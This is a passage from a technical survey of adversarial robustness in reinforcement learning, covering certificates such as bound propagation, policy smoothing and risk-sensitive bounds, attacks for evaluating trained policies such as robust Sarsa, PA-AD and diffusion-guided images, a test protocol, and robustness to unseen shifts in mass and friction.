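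The agent in fact goes left on every permitted observation. The two hidden units move in opposite directions, and their sum is x + 0.5, which is never below 0.9. Interval propagation misses this because it bounds each unit separately. A convex relaxation, which some versions of the smoothness penalty also use, tracks how each unit depends on the input. Here it finds the exact minimum of 0.9 and certifies the action. In larger networks, some units switch between zero and a positive value within the permitted range. The relaxation has to replace the bend in their output with straight-line bounds, so it too can fail to certify an action that no attack could change.

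The action certification rate is the share of actions in a set of runs that a method can certify. The 2020 paper that defined the SA-MDP reports this rate for DQN agents on four Atari games, where the attack could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. The table shows the agents trained with the smoothness penalty and a convex relaxation.

| Game | Certified actions | Undisturbed score | Lowest score under attack |
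|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| Bank Heist | 98.4% | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| Road Runner | 47.5% | 44,638 | 44,678 |

Agents trained with a gradient search instead of the relaxation had a rate of 0 in all four games, although in Pong they also scored 21 under attack. Training with the relaxation makes a network's outputs easy to bound, which is different from making the network hard to attack.

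If every action in an undisturbed run has a certificate, no attack can change that run. The first action stays the same, so the next state does too, and so on to the end. This guarantee covers only the runs the designer checked, because a game with a random start can begin in a state outside those runs.

If an attack changes none of the policy's actions, the return stays the same, but it can also stay the same when some actions change. In Road Runner, more than half of the actions had no certificate, yet the attacks did not lower the score. Loose bounds may explain part of this, and some changed actions are harmless. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of Pong, where the agent's moves matter much more when the ball is approaching the paddle than when it is moving away.

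The return is hard to bound when some actions lack a certificate, because a program would have to follow every action the attack might cause. At the Bank Heist rate, a run of 1,000 steps contains about 16 uncertified actions. If the attack could cause either of two actions at each of these steps, the program would have to simulate 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs, even if the altered runs contained no further uncertified actions. At the Road Runner rate, the exponent would be about 525.

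With continuous actions, almost any change in the observation changes the command slightly, so a certificate can only bound the size of the change. If no permitted observation moves the command by more than U in any state, the policy's value under false observations is at least its worst-case value under the offset adversary of Nie and colleagues with a budget of U. The designer still has to calculate that worst-case value, which requires knowledge of the environment as well as the network.

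A related approach, CARRL, uses bound propagation while the agent is acting. It chooses the action whose Q value has the highest guaranteed minimum over the possible true states. Kumar and colleagues point out that such a guarantee applies to the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong.

### Certifying a whole run by adding noise

Kumar and colleagues avoid following individual actions. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds random noise to every observation before passing it to the policy. The noise is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in every component. The attacker may see the states, the actions and all earlier noise, but must choose each perturbation before the agent draws the noise for that step. If the perturbations have lengths b₁, b₂, … over the run, the budget B limits their combined size:

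√(b₁² + b₂² + …) ≤ B.

The attacker can therefore save its budget for the steps that matter most, unlike an attacker with a fixed limit ε at each step.

Let p be the probability that the return reaches a chosen threshold when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the budget, that probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

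The formula is easiest to derive for a single observation that consists of one number. Shifting the observation by B has the same effect as moving the centre of the noise from 0 to B, which makes low noise values less likely. The attack does the most damage if the run succeeds only when the noise is below some cut-off c. These values have total probability p, so c = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the shift, the probability of a value below c is Φ((c − B)/σ), which equals the bound. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other set of successful values with total probability p loses more probability. In an observation with many components, only the length of the shift matters, because the noise spreads equally in all directions.

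A run with many steps is harder to analyse because the agent's actions may reveal earlier noise, which the attacker can react to. The noisy observations together then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues solve this by working backwards. For any given history, the worst possible damage from the last two perturbations depends only on their combined length, so the attacker could do as much damage by perturbing only the earlier observation by that length. Repeating the argument moves the whole budget to the first observation, where the derivation above applies.

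With p = 0.95 and σ = 0.2, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645, and the guarantees are as follows.

| Attack | B | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.95 |
| Total size 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Total size 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Size 0.05 on each of 200 steps | 0.05 · √200 ≈ 0.71 | 0.03 |

A small perturbation that lasts for the whole run therefore removes almost the entire guarantee. This makes policy smoothing poorly suited to a biased sensor, which is wrong at every step.

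The same formula also bounds the average return. Suppose a run's return is 0, 50 or 100, with probability 0.99 of being at least 50 and probability 0.9 of being 100. The average is 50 · 0.99 + 50 · 0.9 = 94.5. With B = σ, the two probabilities are still at least 0.908 and 0.611, so the average is at least 75.9.

The designer has to estimate p by running the noisy policy, and Kumar and colleagues use 10,000 runs. Even if every run succeeds, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.9997. With σ = 0.2, the guaranteed probability then drops to one half at B = 0.69, which is only a modest certificate against a long attack.

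### What the noise costs

In the two-route problem, suppose the position sensor reads 0 on ledge L and 1 on ledge M, and the agent goes left if the reading is below 0.5. Without noise, no attack that shifts the reading by less than 0.5 has any effect. With noise of σ = 0.2, the agent turns the wrong way 0.6% of the time even without an attack, and the ledge is worth 9.3 instead of 10. An attack of size 0.1 lowers this to 7.5, and one of size 0.2 lowers it to 2.7, which is less than the road is worth. The certificate guarantees exactly these values.

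In this example the noise only makes the policy worse. In return, the designer gets a guarantee without having to know how the policy works. This is useful for a large neural network but unnecessary for a rule with a visible cut-off. More noise strengthens the guarantee for a given p, but it also lowers p. Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training so that the agent learns to cope with it.

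The experiments used Cartpole, Freeway, Mountain Car and a version of Pong that ends after one goal. On Cartpole and the short Pong, smoothed agents' guaranteed return under any attack was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under an actual attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their guaranteed return. The guarantees may be pessimistic, or the attacks may have been weak, since an attacker has trouble steering an agent whose next noise value it cannot predict.

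The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 goals. An attacker who uses a budget of b in each of 21 rounds has a total budget of b√21, so the agent would need about 4.6 times as much noise to keep B/σ the same. The bound also allows for one early perturbation ruining all later rewards, although each round of Pong depends only slightly on the one before.

Changing every pixel by one brightness level also produces a very large total. On an 84 × 84 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the change has length 84/255, or 0.33. Over 250 frames, this requires a budget B of 5.2. With σ = 0.1, B/σ is 52 and the guarantee is practically zero. Bound propagation, by contrast, certified every action in Freeway against pixel changes of this size. Policy smoothing is more useful when the attacker can corrupt only a few observations, or when the designer cannot inspect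 the network.

### Better bounds and policies that are easier to certify

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return directly, without first calculating the probability of reaching each threshold. It limits how far an attack can shift the distribution of runs, then finds the lowest average return that any distribution within this limit could have. It measures the shift with an f-divergence, the average of f(q/p) over undisturbed runs, where p and q are a run's probabilities without and with the attack.

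Searching over all distributions sounds impossible, but an equivalent problem has only two unknown numbers, ν and η:

max over ν > 0 and η of ν [η − E f\*(η + d − J/ν)].

Here d is the largest permitted divergence, J is the return of an undisturbed noisy run, E is the average over such runs, and f\*(x) is the maximum of xy − f(y) over y > 0. The program uses 1,000 runs to choose ν and η, then 10,000 new runs to calculate a bound that holds with 99% confidence.

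Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than policy smoothing, especially in Freeway with large attack budgets, though the advantage shrinks as the noise increases. Kumar and colleagues had already proved that the policy-smoothing bound is the best possible without further assumptions about the task, so if both certificates are valid, the improvement must come from handling the uncertainty of a finite sample better. The new calculation is also faster on Cartpole, at 0.016 seconds per attack budget instead of 0.039, but this hardly matters in practice because running the policy takes much longer. Kumar and colleagues needed about 1.4 seconds for each Freeway run, or almost four hours for 10,000 runs.

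ReCePS also covers a budget that limits the sum of the absolute changes across all components and steps. It uses the total variation between the two distributions, which is at most 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1. With σ = 0.2 and B = 0.1, this is 0.20, so the certificate guarantees that a success probability of 0.95 falls no lower than 0.75. But the sum of absolute changes is never smaller than the combined length that policy smoothing uses, so the earlier bound of 0.87 already covers every attack within this budget. The separate certificate therefore gives no improvement with Gaussian noise.

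A designer can also train a policy that is easier to certify. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, do this for agents that choose among a short list of actions. They aim to increase the certified radius, the largest attack budget at which the guaranteed return stays above a chosen level. They link it to a radius for each state, based on Q values averaged over the noise. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the order of the two cannot change under a perturbation shorter than

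(σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

With σ = 0.2, averages of 0.8 and 0.5 give a radius of 0.084. Raising the first to 0.9 increases the radius to 0.128. CAMP therefore adds a penalty when the gap between the two highest Q values is too small. Applying this penalty to a network that is still learning its Q values would inflate them, so a separate reference network learns the values in the usual way. The network to be deployed learns to imitate the reference network's choices while widening the gaps.

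CAMP still uses the certificate of Kumar and colleagues. On a version of Cartpole in which the agent sees the last five observations, CAMP doubled the certified return at σ = 0.4 for attack budgets between 0.2 and 1, compared with ordinary training on noisy observations. It also did clearly better on a simulated motorway, but the gains on Atari games were smaller. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested agents without noise, the penalty had little effect on the agents' returns. Training with CAMP took about twice as long on five of the six tasks, for example 29.8 hours instead of 14.6 on Freeway.

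CAMP does not make every action secure. Over 10,000 runs of Cartpole, the smallest gap between the two best Q values never exceeded about 0.0002, so in some states a tiny perturbation could still reverse their order. The agent also acts on one noisy observation instead of an average over many, so the noise alone can change its action. The state-by-state radius is therefore best understood as a training target, and the guarantee comes from the 10,000 test runs after training.

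### Certificates that take risk into account

A high guaranteed average can conceal rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to a measure that gives bad runs more weight:

(1/β) ln E[exp(β · return)], with β below 0.

As β approaches 0, the measure approaches the average return. In the two-route problem, an agent that takes the wrong turn on the ledge 1% of the time has an average return of 8.9. The measure is 8.0 with β = −0.01 and drops to −14.7 with β = −0.05, far below the road's return of 5. The measure is never higher than the average return, so any lower bound on the measure is also a lower bound on the average return.

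This measure is difficult to estimate because it depends mostly on rare failures. With β = −0.05 and 10,000 runs, the method's statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, would lower the value in this example from −14.7 to about −30 at 99% confidence, even without an attack.

The certificate assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues prove that this assumption is harmless for the two types of budget in their experiments. It is not harmless for budgets based on higher powers of the perturbations, which the general formulation also allows. For example, if the fourth root of the summed fourth powers is limited to 0.1, a 200-step attack can reach a combined length of 0.38, while an attack on a single number at the first step can reach only 0.1.

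In the experiments, agents trained to avoid risk generally had better certificates, even for their average return. On a simulated lunar lander, the certified return improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8, where the agent became too cautious. The same pattern appeared on Cartpole and in a maintenance problem, where an agent decides when to repair a machine as it wears out. Risk-averse agents repaired the machine earlier, which Li and colleagues suggest made an incorrect wear reading less likely to change the decision.

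### Certificates for wrong actions

A designer can calculate a trained policy's exact worst-case value in the PR-MDP if the environment is small and known. The calculation uses the Bellman equation for the best policy, but replaces the maximum with an average over the trained policy's own actions. If the environment is small but unknown, the pessimistic estimate in the learning algorithm of Liu and colleagues is a certificate that holds with high probability.

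Large networks have a simpler certificate, which is useful only if faults are rare. In a run of T steps, the probability that the PR-MDP adversary never takes control is (1 − α)^T, and in that case the run is the same as an undisturbed one. If the undisturbed policy succeeds with probability p, it therefore succeeds under the adversary with probability at least

(1 − α)^T · p.

For the robot that loses one command a minute (α = 1/6,000), a success probability of 0.95 over 200 steps falls to 0.92 at worst. At α = 0.01 the guaranteed probability is only 0.13, because the calculation counts any run with even one wrong action as a failure.

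The proof behind policy smoothing also works for commands. If the agent adds Gaussian noise to a continuous command and a fault adds an offset, the same formula applies, with B as the combined size of the offsets. The fault must not depend on the noise at the current step, so the certificate would cover a gust of wind but not an attacker who reads the final command.

For agents that choose from a list of actions, Mu and colleagues certify the return against a limited number of altered choices. At each step, the agent switches to another action at random with a small probability e. With two actions and e = 0.1, altering the intended action raises the probability of the wrong action from 0.1 to 0.9. Each altered choice can therefore multiply the probability of failure by at most nine. If the agent fails 1% of the time undisturbed, it fails at most 9% of the time after one altered choice and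 at most 81% after two. The random switch has to come after the attack, so the certificate does not cover a motor that overrides the final command.

### Guarantees for unseen environments

The equilibrium theorem for PAIRED covers every permitted level, but it holds only if training has converged, which a designer cannot normally confirm for neural networks. A statistical guarantee applies to any finished policy, however it was trained. The designer draws N new environments at random, measures the policy's value in each and records the lowest value.

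Suppose that in a share q of all environments the policy would do worse than this lowest value. The probability of drawing N environments without meeting any from the worst share q is (1 − q)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the number of environments needed for 95% confidence:

| Largest share of environments with a lower value | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

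The numbers do not depend on the size of the network or on how many features of the environment can vary. If the designer runs the policy only once in each environment, the same calculation applies to the return of a single run in a new environment. Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee for the average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the designer samples 1,000 environments, the true average is at least the observed average minus 0.039, with 95% confidence.

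These guarantees require a random sample of environments not used in training. Levels that an adversary built or that prioritized level replay stored do not qualify. Certifying the best of several policies requires a larger sample, because the best result may be partly luck. With ten policies, the designer needs 104 environments instead of 59 to certify that at most 5% of environments fall below the bound.

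The real environments must also come from the same distribution as the sample. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1, the share of environments with a lower value could rise from 5% to 15%. An equilibrium theorem does not depend on how often each level occurs.

A statistical guarantee also does not limit how badly the policy can do in the environments the guarantee does not cover. Suppose the ledge in the two-route problem is closed in 1% of environments and the agent always takes it. A sample of 59 environments has a 55% chance of containing no closed ledge. In that case, the designer would correctly conclude that the agent probably earns 10 in at least 95% of environments, but would not learn that it sometimes gets −100.

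A designer can combine policy smoothing with sampled environments because the proof for policy smoothing allows any environment, including one drawn at random before each run. If each of the 10,000 test runs uses a newly drawn maze, p is the probability of success across mazes. The formula then bounds the probability of success in a new maze while an attacker falsifies the observations.

The next table compares the available guarantees for the three types of adversary, where T is the number of steps in a run.

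| | Wrong actions | False observations | Unseen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst-case value | In a small, known model | For a fixed policy in a small, known model | If the designer can list every level and calculate the policy's value on each |
| Guarantee for a neural network | The chance of a run without interference, or smoothing for offsets and altered choices | Bound propagation for single actions, policy smoothing for whole runs | A confidence bound from newly sampled environments |
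| What limits the perturbation | α per step, the total size of offsets, or the number of altered choices | ε per step for bound propagation, B per run for smoothing | The distribution from which the designer samples |
| When the guarantee becomes weak | α is not far below 1/T, offsets are large compared with the noise, or several choices change | The propagated bounds are loose, or B is several times σ | Rare environments matter, or real ones follow another distribution |

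## Testing a trained policy with attacks

An attack on a trained policy gives an upper bound on its worst-case value. If some permitted perturbation lowers the return to 800, the worst case is 800 or less. A certificate gives a lower bound, and the true worst case lies between the two bounds, which can be far apart. The Pong agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with a gradient search in 2020 scored 21 under attack but had no certified actions, so its worst case could be anything from −21 to 21.

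Published results for simulated robots rarely include a certificate, so the evaluator often has only the attack's upper bound on the policy's worst-case return. Stronger attacks bring this bound closer to the true value.

### One hopper under four attacks

Zhang and colleagues attacked an undefended PPO policy for the Hopper task with a budget of ε = 0.075 on rescaled observations. The table shows the policy's average return over 50 runs.

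| Attack | False observation that the agent receives | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3,168 |
| Random noise | A random one within the budget | 2,915 |
| Critic | The one with the lowest value, according to the critic from training | 1,799 |
| Maximal action difference | The one that changes the action probabilities most | 1,505 |
| Robust Sarsa | The one that leads to the worst action, according to a critic trained for the attack | 779 |

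Random noise is a reasonable test for ordinary sensor noise, but it says little about the worst case.

A critic attack works best with an estimate of Q, because it follows the gradient of Q(s, π(ŝ)) to find an observation ŝ that makes the policy choose a poor action in the true state s. PPO learns only the value of states, so the hopper faced a weaker version of the attack. With any algorithm, an inaccurate critic weakens the attack and makes the policy look more robust than it is.

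The maximal action difference attack doesn't need a critic. It performs the same search as the smoothness penalty, so it overestimates the robustness of policies trained with that penalty. One Hopper policy trained with the penalty earned a reward of 3,443 under this attack but only 1,236 under the robust Sarsa attack.

For robust Sarsa, the evaluator runs the finished policy and trains a new critic on the results, by minimising

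Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first sum is the error of Sarsa, a standard method for learning the Q values of a fixed policy. The second sum penalises a critic whose estimates change sharply when the action changes slightly, because the gradient of such a critic is a poor guide for an attack. The weight λ balances the two sums.

An evaluator who tries too few attacks can overestimate a policy's robustness. On the two-legged walker, an undefended policy earned a return of 4,620 when undisturbed and at least 4,469 under each of the first three attacks in the table, but the Robust Sarsa attack reduced its return to 914.

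### Adversaries that plan ahead

All four attacks choose each false observation without planning later ones. In the two-route problem, suppose the agent trusts its observations and the adversary can mislead it at the fork as well as on the ledges. Without further interference, the ledge is worth 10 and the road 5. An attack guided by these values sends the agent down the road. Maximal action difference does the same, because the road is the only other choice. An adversary that plans ahead instead lets the agent take the ledge, where it is most vulnerable, then swaps L and M, and the agent gets −100.

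The worst adversary for a fixed policy solves an ordinary MDP, so an evaluator can train an adversary by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021 with PPO. Their method requires only the ability to run the policy, not access to its gradients. An undefended ant earned 268 under the robust Sarsa attack but −872 under the learned adversary, which made it run backwards.

The new test, which used learned adversaries, also reversed the ranking of two hopper policies, one defended by training on critic attacks and one undefended. Under the robust Sarsa attack, the defended policy scored 1,219 and the undefended one 794. Under learned adversaries, the defended policy scored only 291 and the undefended one 636.

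This kind of adversary must output one number for every number in the observation, which makes it slow to train when observations are large. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the task in two with a method called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director). A learned "director" picks the direction in which to push the agent's action, and a gradient search then finds the permitted observation that pushes the action furthest in that direction. The director has much less to learn, since an Atari game has at most 18 actions but thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director still produces a worst-case adversary if the search is exact. The evaluator needs access to the policy's gradients to run the search.

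PA-AD reduced the undefended hopper's return from 636 to 160. It also lowered the returns of policies that had seemed robust. Each cell below gives the lowest return reported in early 2021, followed by the return under PA-AD.

| Body | Smoothness penalty | Learned adversary, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,239 / 1,224 |
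| Ant | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,028 / 2,512 | 4,806 / 2,576 |

The best ant policy had seemed to keep 70% of its undisturbed return under attack, but the new adversary, PA-AD, reduced that to 4%. Even these figures are only upper bounds on the worst-case return, and PA-AD is not always the strongest attack. On an undefended half-cheetah, the older learned adversary reduced the return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD.

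### When the adversary fails to learn

A learned adversary can fail to train, which makes the policy under test look robust. On Pong, with each pixel changed by at most a twentieth of one brightness level, an undefended DQN scored 20 against the older kind of learned adversary, almost the same as under random noise. Against PA-AD it scored −21, the lowest possible score. Even a simple gradient attack that made the agent's preferred action less likely lowered the score to −10.

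A policy's measured robustness also depends on the adversary's training settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) trained PA-AD adversaries with 432 combinations of settings against six defences. The strongest 5% of combinations against one defence had little in common with the strongest 5% against another. An evaluator who copies settings from an earlier paper will therefore tend to overestimate robustness.

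Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, while earlier work typically used 30 to about 200. Testing all six defences on one simulated body took about 8,300 hours of processor time, or nearly 1,400 hours per defence. A smaller search may be enough for a first look. When they tried up to 56 random settings for robust Sarsa, the strongest attacks came close to those from the full grid but never beat them.

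In these tests on the half-cheetah, WocaR's return fell from 5,666 to −89. The return of ATLA, which trains an adversary alongside the agent, fell from 5,401 to 343. Andam and colleagues tested each method without the smoothness penalty that earlier experiments had often added to it, so the stronger attacks are only part of the reason for these drops.

The average return over all attackers rises when the evaluator adds weak ones, even though the policy hasn't changed. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum return or the average over the strongest few per cent of attackers. The minimum gives the tightest upper bound on the worst-case return, but it is partly due to chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 500 and the evaluator averages 50 runs for each of 200 equally strong attackers, the lowest average will be about 190 too low by chance alone. Repeating the attack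 that produced the lowest average on new runs, and using the new average, removes this error.

### Images that change their meaning

The attacks described so far stay within a norm ball, the set of observations within a distance ε of the true one. For images, this usually means that no pixel changes by more than a few brightness levels. Such changes can cause a network to make mistakes, but they leave a pedestrian in the picture clearly visible. Removing the pedestrian would change some pixels by far more than ε.

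In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks of this second kind. They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic image step by step, and steered it towards images that lead the agent to take a harmful action. One version of the attack continues the true history but alters a detail, such as the pedestrian. The other continues a false history, so the agent might see a car that has already passed the crossing.

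The tests covered five defences, including agents trained with the smoothness penalty or WocaR and two that use their own diffusion models to clean up observations. The table gives the range of the five defences' average scores when the attack acts at every step.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no attack | Defended agents, true history | Defended agents, false history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 to −14 | −21 to −20.6 |
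| Freeway | 34.1 | 10.2 to 22.0 | 10.6 to 20.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −375 to −116 | −337 to −302 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 0.9 to 20.8 | 0.6 to 6.2 |

Norm-bounded attacks did far less damage than the diffusion attacks to the best of these defences. On Freeway, one agent that cleans up its observations still scored 28.5 when an attack could change every pixel by up to 15 brightness levels. The diffusion attacks lowered its score to 21.8 and 10.6.

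These results are consistent with the certificates for norm-bounded changes, because the false images lie outside the certified budget. However, they undermine the assumption that a false image leaves the best action unchanged, which Li, Zhang and colleagues use to argue that robustness need not reduce nominal performance. For example, a driver should brake for a pedestrian, but the best action for a false image of a clear road is to drive on.

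A policy may score low under such an attack without being at fault, because no policy can recognise a false image from the camera alone if the image is realistic and fits everything the agent has seen. The designer may need a second sensor or a more cautious route, like the road in the two-route problem. Sun and colleagues note that a single true observation can expose the false-history version of the attack, while the true-history version can make objects vanish abruptly. In their view, no existing attack fully succeeds in changing what an image means while keeping it consistent over time and close to the true scene.

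The attacker in this study sees the true state in real time, knows the policy and its defences, and needs a separate diffusion model for each environment. But a frozen camera can also produce a realistic image that misrepresents the current state, so the problem can arise without a skilled attacker.

### A test protocol

1. Measure the undisturbed return on new runs and report it beside every attacked return.
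2. Run random noise, maximal action difference and robust Sarsa. For agents with a short list of actions, use a gradient attack on the preferred action instead of robust Sarsa.
3. Train several kinds of adversary against the final policy, including any memory or filter it will use, and tune their settings for this policy.
4. Attack the actions as well as the observations, first separately and then with one adversary in control of both.
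5. Repeat the strongest attacks at 1.5 and 2 times the training budget.
6. Train the policy again from at least ten random starting points and attack every result.
7. Rerun the most damaging attack on new runs, and report the return together with the budget and any certificate.

The undisturbed return matters because a defence can lower it while making the policy more robust. Andam and colleagues' own defence, Advis, estimates worst-case returns by reweighting runs the agent has already made. The hopper trained with Advis had the highest return under attack, 1,569 compared with 1,129 for the smoothness penalty, but its undisturbed return was only 2,600, compared with 3,555. The better choice depends on how often the designer expects disturbances.

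In step 4, two attacks designed separately can cancel out. On ledge L, a swapped observation makes the agent choose right, and an attack that reverses its command then sends it safely left. A single adversary with access to both channels would attack only one of them. Schott and colleagues describe two collections of environments for such tests, Robust Gymnasium and the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. They consider the tools for reinforcement learning less mature than those for image classifiers.

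Testing a policy with a larger attack budget than it was trained for shows how it fails if the designer has underestimated the error. Under the robust Sarsa attack, the Advis walker earned 3,190 at its training budget of 0.05, 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1.

Repeated training measures how reliable a method is but does not replace testing the policy the designer will deploy. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method, ranked them using attacks that needed less computation, and trained adversaries against only the median agent. This saved computation, but the median agent under those attacks may not be the median under trained adversaries.

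### Results that should make an evaluator suspicious

A trained adversary has probably failed to learn if it does no more damage than random noise, or if the policy's return is higher when the adversary has a larger budget. The larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one, so the true worst-case return cannot be higher.

A return that stays flat as the attack budget grows is harder to interpret. A half-cheetah trained with another defence, Radial, had a return between 4,028 and 4,036 under robust Sarsa at budgets from 0.05 to 0.15. Its return also stayed above 4,000 under two other kinds of learned adversary at 0.15, which makes real robustness more likely. The evaluator can keep raising the budget until the policy fails. If it never fails, either the attack is broken or the policy ignores its observations.

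Small relative losses can also be misleading. For the hopper trained with attacks on every step, return fell by only about 41% under the strongest attack, from 6.1 to 3.6, but this hopper could not hop even when it was not attacked.

An attacked return clearly below a certified lower bound means that the certificate, the attack or the evaluator's measurement of the budget is wrong. Errors in shared code are a risk. Andam and colleagues found that later projects had copied an error in the noisy gradient search for the smoothness penalty, which made the noise that the search depends on far too small early in training. A similar error in an attack would make every policy look robust.

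Finally, giving the attacker more computation should eventually stop lowering the return. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues increased the gradient search from 10 steps to 50 for their most robust Atari agents, and the scores did not fall any further. If the return is still falling when the evaluator's time runs out, the lowest return found is probably well above the worst case.

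## Testing on shifts the policy was not trained for

Evaluators mostly test a policy against the kind of disturbance it was trained against, but a robot in use will meet other kinds too. For example, a controller trained against wrong commands may have to work with a crooked camera, and one trained against false observations may have to carry a load.

Training against one fault can protect against another if the agent learns a behaviour that is safe whatever the fault. In the two-route problem, an agent trained with α = 0.1 takes the road, which is also the right choice if an adversary swaps the appearance of the ledges. If the fork also had a third path, where going left always gives a reward of 8 and going right gives −100, an agent trained against swapped observations would take it, because the best action there does not depend on the observation. But if the agent's motor reversed one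 turn in ten, the path's expected reward would be 0.9 · 8 − 0.1 · 100 = −2.8, compared with 5 for the road.

A same-channel test disturbs the same thing the training adversary disturbed, for example the actions. A cross-channel test disturbs something else, such as the observations or the robot's mass. A new-layout test puts the agent in different surroundings.

A policy can do well on a new shift for several reasons. Suppose a policy trained against an adversary copes better with a heavier robot than an ordinary policy does. The adversary may have produced forces that resemble extra weight, so training covered the shift. It may also have acted as a regulariser, or driven the agent into states it would not otherwise have explored. Or the experimenters may have chosen their settings by looking at results on the heavier robot. Only the first explanation lets a designer predict which other shifts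 the policy will withstand.

### Pushes in training, different bodies and floors in use

Pinto and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2017. They trained policies while an adversary pushed on the simulated bodies, whose mass and friction stayed at the standard values. They then tested the policies with changes to the torso's mass, the friction, or both. The baseline was trained with the same algorithm, trust region policy optimization, but without an adversary.

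When friction moved away from its training value, the baseline's return fell sharply, while the return of the policies trained with RARL fell less. The RARL policies also performed better than the baseline when mass changed. When friction and mass changed together, the RARL policies had higher returns under most combinations on the hopper and the half-cheetah.

The adversary's behaviour suggests that training covered part of the shift. The adversary learned to apply forces that counteracted gravity and reduced friction when the hopper's foot was on the ground. The agent had therefore trained on something like a slippery floor, even though the friction coefficient stayed the same.

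Some of RARL's advantage may also come from scoring higher before the shift. In the unchanged environments, the best RARL policies scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah and 5,854 on the two-legged walker, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for the best baseline policies. A policy that starts 7 or 8% higher can lose as much reward as the baseline and still finish ahead. On the hopper, the best policies scored about the same, 3,590 for RARL and 3,614 for the baseline, but RARL still had the higher average.

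Later work made the tests harder. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) introduced RAP, which trains the agent against several adversaries so that it does not adapt to only one. The paper's friction tests raise the friction coefficient on some parts and lower it on others. In one hopper test, the torso and leg have a coefficient of 1.3, while the floor, thigh and foot have 0.7. Adapting to uniformly slippery or uniformly rough surfaces is not enough to pass such a test. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also trains against a group of adversaries. When mass and friction varied together, its method clearly improved on earlier ones for the hopper and the half-cheetah, but was only competitive on the walker.

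### Wrong actions in training, new masses in use

Tessler and colleagues tested whether training with wrong actions helps a policy control a body of a different mass. They trained five hopper policies for each combination of settings, then ran each policy for 100 episodes, without an adversary, on masses not used in training. The baseline was DDPG with its best-performing exploration method.

PR-MDP training beat this baseline when α was in its best range. NR-MDP training often did well too, but less reliably. This fits poorly with the theory, because the NR-MDP can reproduce a heavier body exactly, while the PR-MDP can only approximate one.

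The hopper scores probably overstate how well both methods perform. Tessler and colleagues used the test masses to choose among 60 combinations of settings for each model (five values of α, four update ratios and three exploration methods). Even if all 60 were equally good, the best would score about 2.3 standard errors above the average by chance.

Their results on other bodies are better evidence, because they kept the settings they had chosen on the hopper. These tests also replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. Both kinds of training beat DDPG on most bodies, although PR-MDP training did not beat it on the inverted pendulum.

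The PR-MDP and NR-MDP seem to gain for different reasons, because only the PR-MDP lost its advantage when the agent gathered its data undisturbed. Regularisation is therefore a plausible explanation for the NR-MDP's gains, while the PR-MDP also needs the unusual states that the adversary leads the agent into. To test whether the adversary's choice of actions matters, a designer can train an ordinary agent whose actions are replaced at random at the same rate. If that agent copes equally well with the new masses, the adversary's choices added no benefit.

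### Stronger baselines and weaker advantages

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable result in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They trained agents with PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP to balance a pole on a cart, then disturbed the observations or the commands, or pushed the tip of the pole. Each disturbance was random noise, a sudden and lasting step, a brief impulse or a repeating wave. The table shows which agents coped best.

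| Disturbance | Force on the pole | Commands | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No clear difference | RAP | PPO at high noise levels |
| Lasting step | RARL, by a small margin | PPO | PPO |
| Brief impulse | PPO | SAC, PPO and RARL, all ahead of RAP | Little effect on any agent |
| Sawtooth wave | RARL, at low strength | PPO | All failed quickly |

RARL did best by a small margin in two of the tests that pushed on the pole, which resemble its training. Adversarial training had no consistent advantage when the disturbance affected commands or observations. PPO, which trained without an adversary, performed almost perfectly under a lasting error of up to 5 newtons in the commanded force.

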